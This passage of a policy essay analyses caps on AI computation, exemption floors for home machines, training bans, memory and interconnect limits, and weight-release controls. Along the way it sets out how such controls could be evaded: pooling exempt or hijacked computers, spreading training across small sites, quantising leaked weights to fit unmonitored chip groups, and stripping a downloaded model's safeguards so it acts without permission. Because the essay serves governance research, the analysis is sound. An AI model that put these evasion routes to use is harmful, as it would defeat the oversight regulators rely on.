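The second leak comes from the number of exempt machines. A thousand computers of 10^15 FLOP/s together reach 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which Aguirre would require a large cluster to report. A hundred thousand of them would reach his starting cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. A thousand gaming cards at $2,000 each would cost $2 million.

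The same problem weakened the export controls. GAO called them "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines, and buyers could connect many exempt ones. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a country subject to the stricter rules.

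However, a cluster delivers less than its computers' combined power because they lose time handing out tasks and exchanging results. These clusters performed at most a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some work was impractical to run on clusters.

Work divides well when each machine can do its part without waiting for the others. A thousand computers can read a thousand documents, make a thousand attempts at the same programming problem, or run agents that occasionally send each other text. Work needs fast links between machines when each step depends on another machine's results. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, from its investigation of technology transfers to China, gives the example of problems in which data at one point affect other variables, as often happens in national security work. If a simulation divides a flow of air among a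 thousand computers, each one needs data from the edges of its neighbours' sections before it can calculate the next moment.

A large AI model falls between these cases. Suppose a model is too big for one gaming card, so its layers are divided among 30. Each token must pass through all 30 cards in turn. If the cards are in different homes and each transfer takes 20 milliseconds, the transfers alone add 0.6 seconds per token, so a single conversation gets fewer than two tokens a second. If the cards are in one room and each transfer takes a tenth of a millisecond, the delay is 3 milliseconds per token. The cards can work on different conversations at once, so slow links reduce total output much less than they reduce the speed of each reply.

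Pooling everyday machines over the internet works better for running many agents than for running very fast ones. A cap is meant to prevent both, so one that exempted these machines would limit agents' speed better than their number. Training is harder to spread across machines than running agents, though start-ups have trained small models this way.

A government could exempt individual machines and still ban large pools of them, but it would have to find the pools. A thousand graphics cards in one building would draw roughly half a megawatt at 500 watts each, so a power company might notice. An inspector who watches only data centres would have little chance of finding the same cards spread across a thousand homes. The owners might not know their machines were part of a pool, since criminals have long assembled networks of hijacked home computers.

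GAO's interviewees suggested ways to control pooling, such as restricting the switches and cards that link computers. Officials and companies thought this nearly impossible because the equipment was cheap and available worldwide. Another suggestion was to raise the export limit to whatever speed a cluster of exempt machines could reach. That would make the rule consistent, but such a high limit would be hard to distinguish from no cap.

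### Would large operators keep their lead?

Efficiency gains do not necessarily give everyone the same level of performance. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those who spend the most also improve.

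Their model can be written in one line:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on computation for training, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone could then afford that classifier, but a company that still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

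On this account, large developers usually discover dangerous abilities first and stay ahead as those abilities spread. They could use the lead for defence, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They can also afford to run more copies of a model, or faster ones. The lead shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because the leader has little room to improve while others catch up. It can disappear if the leader publishes its model's weights.

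The model concerns training budgets, but the same reasoning applies to a limit on inference. A falling cap cancels the performance effect for large operators but leaves the access effect for everyone below the cap. A system at the initial cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is 100,000 times as fast as a gaming card. If the cap falls threefold a year and cards get 1.3 times faster each year, the ratio drops to about 110 after five years and to one after 8.5 years. If the cap stays at 10^20 FLOP/s, the ratio is still about 27,000 after five years.

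A falling cap on large operators would therefore remove much of their lead in the speed of a single system, but not all their advantages. The cap applies to each system, so a company could still run hundreds of separate ones. Checking software for security flaws is easy to split up, so a defender could spread it across many permitted clusters. A large developer would also keep its lead in training, because a gaming card running at its full 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 32,000 years to perform the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre's training cap allows.

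Early warning might suffer more. Suppose an ability needs ten times the speed the cap allows when the cap reaches the floor. With g = 3, the ability becomes legal about two years later, at the same time for a company as for anyone with an exempt machine of that speed. Without the cap, the company would probably have discovered it much earlier and could have warned the government. The company might still find the ability by running the model at a tenth of the speed, but not if it depends on acting quickly or on many agents working together.

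### Time to adapt

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a large developer's discovery of an ability and its wider spread. They want developers to tell governments what they find, so that people can prepare defences. In 2025, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, called much the same interval an "adaptation buffer" and argued for using it to make society more resilient instead of relying on efforts to stop the ability from spreading.

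The best argument for a floor is that losing control is more tolerable after a delay. A government does not need to keep an ability off home computers forever if it has time to fix vulnerable software, train bank staff to expect cloned voices, or improve screening for dangerous orders at biology laboratories.

How much time a floor provides depends on how much computing power an ability needs when it first appears. If it first appears in a system that needs 10^18 FLOP/s, an exempt machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s can match it after efficiency improves a hundredfold. That takes 4.2 years with g = 3, two years with g = 10, and a year and a half at the fastest measured rate, 22-fold a year. If the ability first appears in a single conversation with a model like DeepSeek's, which needs about 10^12 FLOP/s, the floor adds no time, and the only delay is the six to twelve months by which models that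 fit on a gaming card trail the frontier.

The longer buffer is useful only if someone is allowed to study the ability in the meantime. If the cap applied to every large operator without exception, defenders would have to prepare for something they could not legally run at full speed. So a government that wanted the buffer would probably have to let supervised laboratories exceed the cap. Aguirre's plan leaves some room for this, since the agency could raise the cap for developers with very strong safety guarantees.

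The main objection is that some harms leave no time to adapt, however early the warning. Pilz and colleagues note that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better models. A software company can send out a repair in days, but people can't update their immune systems that way. Heim and Pilz add that some dangerous tools may never need much computation, such as specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host.

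The export controls had a similar limit. A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, concluded that a country new to nuclear weapons could probably produce only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate. Faster computers would most help China's more advanced programme, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Restricting computers could therefore slow the refinement of an arsenal but not the development of a first, crude bomb.

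For abilities that favour attackers, Heim and Pilz recommend acting early, including by restricting access to computation to slow the spread of those abilities. A floor hinders this once such an ability can run on an exempt machine. But removing the floor might not help much, since one unmonitored computer could be enough. As Barnett argues, it would be better to prevent the training of a model with such an ability.

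### What a floor still prevents

A floor would still block very large, fast groups of agents under one operator, at least if the operator needs a data centre to run them. If each agent needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a system at 10^16 FLOP/s can run 5,000 agents and one at 10^20 can run 50 million. After five years at g = 3, the same systems could run about 1.2 million and 12 billion. The number of agents would grow well past 5,000, but an operator limited to 10^16 could still run only one ten-thousandth as many as it could at 10^20.

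Whether that is enough depends on the kind of harm. If 10,000 agents could do something catastrophic regardless of what anyone else had, a fixed floor of 10^16 would prevent it for less than eight months at g = 3. If the danger is that one operator overpowers everyone else, how many agents it has relative to its rivals matters more than the absolute number. Pilz and colleagues observe that in direct contests, such as trading, even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards. An operator with 10,000 times as many agents as any rival would be in a much stronger position than one of many operators with similar systems.

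A floor would also avoid the cost and intrusion of enforcing a cap on home computers, but the limit would get looser every year. The second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), set out three premises for effective controls that can help test whether a given floor is worth that trade-off: some important problem must require more computing power than the exempt machines provide, somebody dangerous must be able to pursue it, and the faster machines must have features that make them controllable. It found the controls still viable in 1998 but much weaker than before, because few uses clearly satisfied all three premises.

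A cap that stopped above everyday machines could still limit very large groups of agents, because they need data centres, which are big, expensive and fairly easy to find. It would not limit the fraud and disinformation campaigns that Puri modelled, because an ordinary computer is already fast enough to run them. As efficiency improved, other abilities would also come to run on ordinary computers.

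The government would therefore have to repeat the test before each increase in the floor, and the US record on this is poor. Congress wrote much the same questions into the 1998 law, yet the GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the report for that year's change had again not fully answered them. One proposal from the 1990s debate would have made increases nearly automatic by tying the limit to a multiple of the speed of mass-produced processors. GAO quotes an official who objected that such a rule would ignore national security. The same objection applies to any floor that follows gaming card sales, since sales figures don't show what the cards can do with next year's models.

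## Are there other limits that would avoid the choice?

None of the alternatives fully avoids the choice between policing everyday machines and letting the limit loosen each year. An international ban on training dangerous models comes closest, because it would not control what people run at home. But it works only if governments start before anyone has made such a model. It also loosens as researchers find ways to train with less computing power, so its drafters want to restrict that research too. Controls on releasing weights, limits on memory or links, and rules based on ability each cover part of the problem. Combining these measures could postpone the choice, perhaps by decades if research slowed down.

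### Stopping dangerous models from being made

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), centers on limits on training. Governments would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's training cap. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Governments would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. These limits are strict enough that they would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-OSS-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

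Anyone with a group of AI chips faster than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and about 48 RTX 4090s would match their speed. At half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would do 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but take two years to do 10^24, so a smaller group working alone would be too slow to break the ban in a practical amount of time.

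The agreement has no general inference cap. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and people could still run them at home. The drafters accept this because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Models have improved a lot since then. If that judgement no longer holds, governments would have to control inference too, which the drafters expect to be more invasive.

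It is unclear whether home computers would be left alone, because the drafters have not finished defining an AI chip. The draft currently counts GPUs as AI chips, and inspectors would track each new AI chip until its buyer installed it in a declared cluster. Read literally, this could stop shops from selling new gaming cards. The drafters probably don't intend that, since another article lets small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities. They also expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type that gaming cards generally lack.

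### What slower research would do to the dates

A training limit loosens over time for much the same reason as an inference cap. The drafters assume that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, and conclude that inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year. They expect that, if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

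*Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every such policy eventually breaks down, once training runs become too small to police. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same model would take 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s could do that in a week, and one RTX 4090 could do it in just under a year if the model fitted in its memory.

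The agreement therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI and into methods for training outside monitored facilities. It also restricts work on faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The drafters would like to stop this progress completely, but Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a partial slowdown more realistic. He assumes that under the agreement software efficiency would still improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%, compared with threefold for software and 37% for hardware now.

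Slower research would also delay when a falling inference cap reaches everyday machines. The table shows when this would happen at Rahman's slower rates, using the earlier formula and a cap that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s.

| Research | Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Yearly gain in machine speed (h) | Years until the cap reaches a gaming card | Years until the cap reaches a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
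| Continues as assumed earlier | 3 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Slows for chips only | 3 | 1.06 | 10 | 13 |
| Slows for algorithms only | 1.5 | 1.3 | 17 | 22 |
| Slows for both | 1.5 | 1.06 | 25 | 32 |

Rahman's rates are assumptions, and they describe training methods and performance per dollar rather than inference and the speed of a typical device. Under them, slowing algorithm research doubles the time before falling limits reach a gaming card, while slowing chip research alone adds only a year and a half. An exemption floor would also loosen more slowly. After five years, a machine at the floor could do 7.6 times as much work as it could at the start if g = 1.5, compared with 243 times if g = 3.

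### The cost of restricting research

The drafters themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Governments would have to ban people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the restricted research. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, but the boundary could be hard to draw, because a more efficient way to train a diagnostic model might also work for a chatbot.

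The drafters find a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also restricted the spread of encryption techniques as military technology until 1996. Neither precedent shows that the rules would work for AI, because someone who learns a better algorithm may need only a few chips to use it, rather than the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires.

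The small number of people involved would make enforcement easier than it sounds. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers, one paper considers more than 20 ways to check compliance, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code. The paper identifies whistleblower protection as an easy first step because it needs no new technology.

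But Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors. Tracking people would also matter much less if AI systems did the research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises a similar doubt about technical controls. Its author sees no fundamental reason why controls such as bandwidth limits would have to slow research if developers already have AI that can quickly invent new algorithms.

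Even a well-enforced ban would let existing abilities spread to smaller machines. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a developer could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens without reaching 10^22 FLOP. If those tokens included answers from a large existing model, the developer could produce a better phone model without anyone's approval. This spread is acceptable only if the existing models are safe enough for everyone to have.

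### Withholding the weights

If a company has already trained a dangerous model, a government could still forbid it to publish the weights but let it offer the model through a supervised service. Home computers would not need limits, because people would have no file to download. But the ban has to come before the weights are released. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if the company had shared the weights with only a small group, though it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

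A release rule would require a big change from developers. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of publishing a model's weights, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the first four approaches, and most met none. These results don't show that the released models were dangerous.

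A regulator who approves a release also has to consider what people might later do with the model. Users can remove its safeguards, train it further, distil it into a smaller model or let it reason for longer. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that is. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out many models that are harmless as published.

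This limit would mainly hurt people who need local AI for privacy or want to adapt a model themselves. They could keep the models they have, but a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company would have to do without newer ones. If regulators stopped approving stronger releases, the gap between home models and the frontier would grow by up to a year every year, unless developers found other ways to improve small models. Most users would lose much less if regulators blocked only the few models that failed a test.

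The control would also weaken over time, because others could train an equivalent model. If a withheld model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, a developer could match it with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about ten months. One country couldn't prevent this alone. Three of the five laptop models compared earlier came from Chinese companies, and Americans can download them as easily as anyone else. So release controls would only delay the spread of such models unless other countries adopted them too, along with limits on training.

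### Limiting memory instead of speed

MIRI's agreement originally monitored only groups of chips above a certain speed, so a developer could avoid monitoring by dividing a large training run among many smaller groups. In one such method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes, average them and continue. This needs far less communication than ordinary training, in which chips exchange results at every step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warned in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods make training harder to detect and shut down.

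Rahman built a simulator to estimate how large a training run someone could carry out using sites no faster than 16 H100s, connected by ordinary internet at 100 megabits a second. In about two years, two such sites could exceed 10^24 FLOP with hardware costing $1.6 million. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP would take 34 sites and about $31 million. These totals allow for the efficiency lost by spreading the work out. The estimates for large networks are uncertain because the simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Also, the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

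Memory matters because each site has to hold a copy of the model, or a large part of one. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore added a memory limit, under which a group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes needs monitoring even if it is slow. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The limit would not stop the $1.6 million run, because that run uses H100s, and 16 of them have exactly 1,280 gigabytes.

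No single consumer machine discussed so far comes near the limit.

| Machine | Memory | Number needed to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB, shared with other functions | 161 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 41 |
| Largest MacBook Pro | 128 GB, shared with other functions | 11 |
| A100 data-centre chip | 80 GB | 17 |
| GB200 server rack | 13,824 GB | 1 |

Even these numbers apply only if the law counts every kind of memory a graphics chip can use. MIRI's post uses the term "high-bandwidth memory" in explaining the change but "accelerator memory" in the proposed definition. If the law counted only high-bandwidth memory, gaming cards, laptops and phones would generally have no memory that counts.

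A much lower memory limit could in theory replace a cap on inference speed. It would suit home computers better, because memory rather than arithmetic determines which models they can run. The 1,280-gigabyte limit does little to restrain inference, since the leading open models take up about a terabyte. To keep a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek R1 off unmonitored machines, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 335 gigabytes, which would still exempt every laptop and gaming card in the table. But excluding Qwen3.6 27B, which scores far higher than GPT-OSS-120B on the laptop index, would require a limit below 15 gigabytes, and that would cover a current top gaming card and many laptops.

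A fixed memory limit would also become less restrictive over time, because developers keep fitting better models into the same amount of memory. It therefore works better as a safeguard for a training ban than as a substitute for an inference cap. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes doesn't affect everyday machines, but makes large secret training runs more expensive.

### Limiting the links between chips

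A regulator could also slow the connections between servers. In ordinary training, copies of a model on different servers have to exchange huge amounts of data to stay identical, but they can work separately when answering questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that each server group training a model the size of DeepSeek R1 would need to exchange about 10^11 bytes a second. A group running the model would need about 10^6, a hundred thousand times less.

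They tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text answers averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore allowed normal inference but made training impractically slow. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes but still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected.

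This evidence is promising, but the test was very small. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings. Another problem is that some newer kinds of training consist mostly of inference, so they might fit within the limit.

If the goal is to cap inference, the larger problem is that a link limit allows inference by design, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that it cannot distinguish one model from another. The 10,000 cooperating agents in the earlier example exchange less than a megabyte of text a second, so they could work together under the limit as long as each agent's model fitted within one server group.

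A single home computer has no links to other servers that a regulator could slow. A government could slow the internet to make distributed training harder, and Rahman's simulator suggests that this would work if the limit were severe enough. In the simulator, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises from about $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $2.8 billion at 10. But the average US download speed was 310 megabits a second in April 2026, so the government would have to slow typical home connections about thirtyfold to reach the lower speed. It would also have to find sites that ignored the limit, and Rahman considers bandwidth caps too easy for a determined developer to evade.

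### Regulating what a model can do, or what people do with it

Aguirre expects governments to need rules based on a model's risk or abilities if computation stops being a useful guide. In principle, such rules would not have to be loosened. A law against providing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would apply whether the model needs a data centre or only a phone.

But the regulator first has to measure the ability. MIRI's drafters say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict this with confidence beforehand. A regulator can test the model after training, but by then somebody could steal it. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Results also depend on how people run the model. Repeated attempts nearly doubled the share of tasks that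 Suvarna and colleagues' small model solved, so a test with one attempt could greatly understate what a patient user could do with it.

A company that runs a model for customers can keep to the conditions of a licence because it controls the model, but an individual at home can change the model after the developer has tested it. For example, somebody might download a model licensed as a chatbot, remove its safeguards and write a short program that lets it issue commands without asking for permission. The system would then be much more autonomous, but the regulator would have no company to contact and no reason to suspect a change.

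The government could license home users instead, much as it licenses drivers. But without some form of monitoring, the police can't see a model running on a home computer the way they can see a car on the road. A licence would mainly add a penalty after someone had caused harm. That could work reasonably well for fraud, which is already illegal whatever software the fraudster uses, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause.

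Liability has a similar weakness. If someone's home model helps cause $100 million of damage and the owner has $300,000, a court can't make the owner pay the rest. Joint and several liability would let the victims sue the company that published the weights, which might make companies more careful about releasing models. But this is in effect another control on release, and it can't remove weights that are already public from circulation. It would also do little about a foreign company that the court can't reach. Barnett thinks regimes based mainly on liability or companies' own safety reports suit governments willing to accept considerably less assurance.

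### Combining the limits

A government that found each measure too weak on its own could combine them by lowering the cap for large operators, exempting devices below a fixed floor, and controlling the training and release of new models. MIRI's agreement already includes some of the necessary powers, since its technical body could restrict the FLOP/s at which chips run in monitored facilities. The agreement mentions this power as a way to separate permitted inference from prohibited workloads, but governments could also use it to impose a falling cap. The floor could be set at the speed of 16 H100s.

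A cap starting at 10^20 FLOP/s would fall to that floor in about eight years at g = 3, or 22 years at g = 1.5. In 16-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 is 48 times slower than the floor, so gaming cards would take about 15 years to reach it if they improved 1.3-fold a year, and more than 60 years if they improved 6% a year. Until then, the government would not have to inspect gaming cards or raise the floor for them.

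The parts would also support each other. Research restrictions would slow the loosening below the floor. Controls on new models would make that loosening less dangerous, because home computers would mostly run better versions of models that regulators had already judged acceptable. The cap would limit how many copies of those models one operator could run together. It would add little if every permitted model were sure to be safe even in large numbers, but nobody can currently guarantee that.

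Several problems would remain. Existing models could still write fraudulent e-mails on ordinary computers. At g = 1.5, a machine at the floor could do 58 times as much work after ten years as at the start. People could also pool exempt machines to run many agents. MIRI's definition would cover such a pool, because it includes any chips networked to work together. But MIRI concedes, when discussing distributed training, that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Once the cap had fallen to the floor, the government would face the original choice again.

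The scheme would fail much faster if the weights of a dangerous model leaked. A terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, a group just small enough to escape monitoring. The drafters allow for halving the threshold to eight H100s, whose 640 gigabytes couldn't hold the full weights. But reducing 16-bit weights to 4 bits each would shrink a terabyte to about 250 gigabytes, which would fit. The government would then have to search for still smaller groups of chips, and the drafters already expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.
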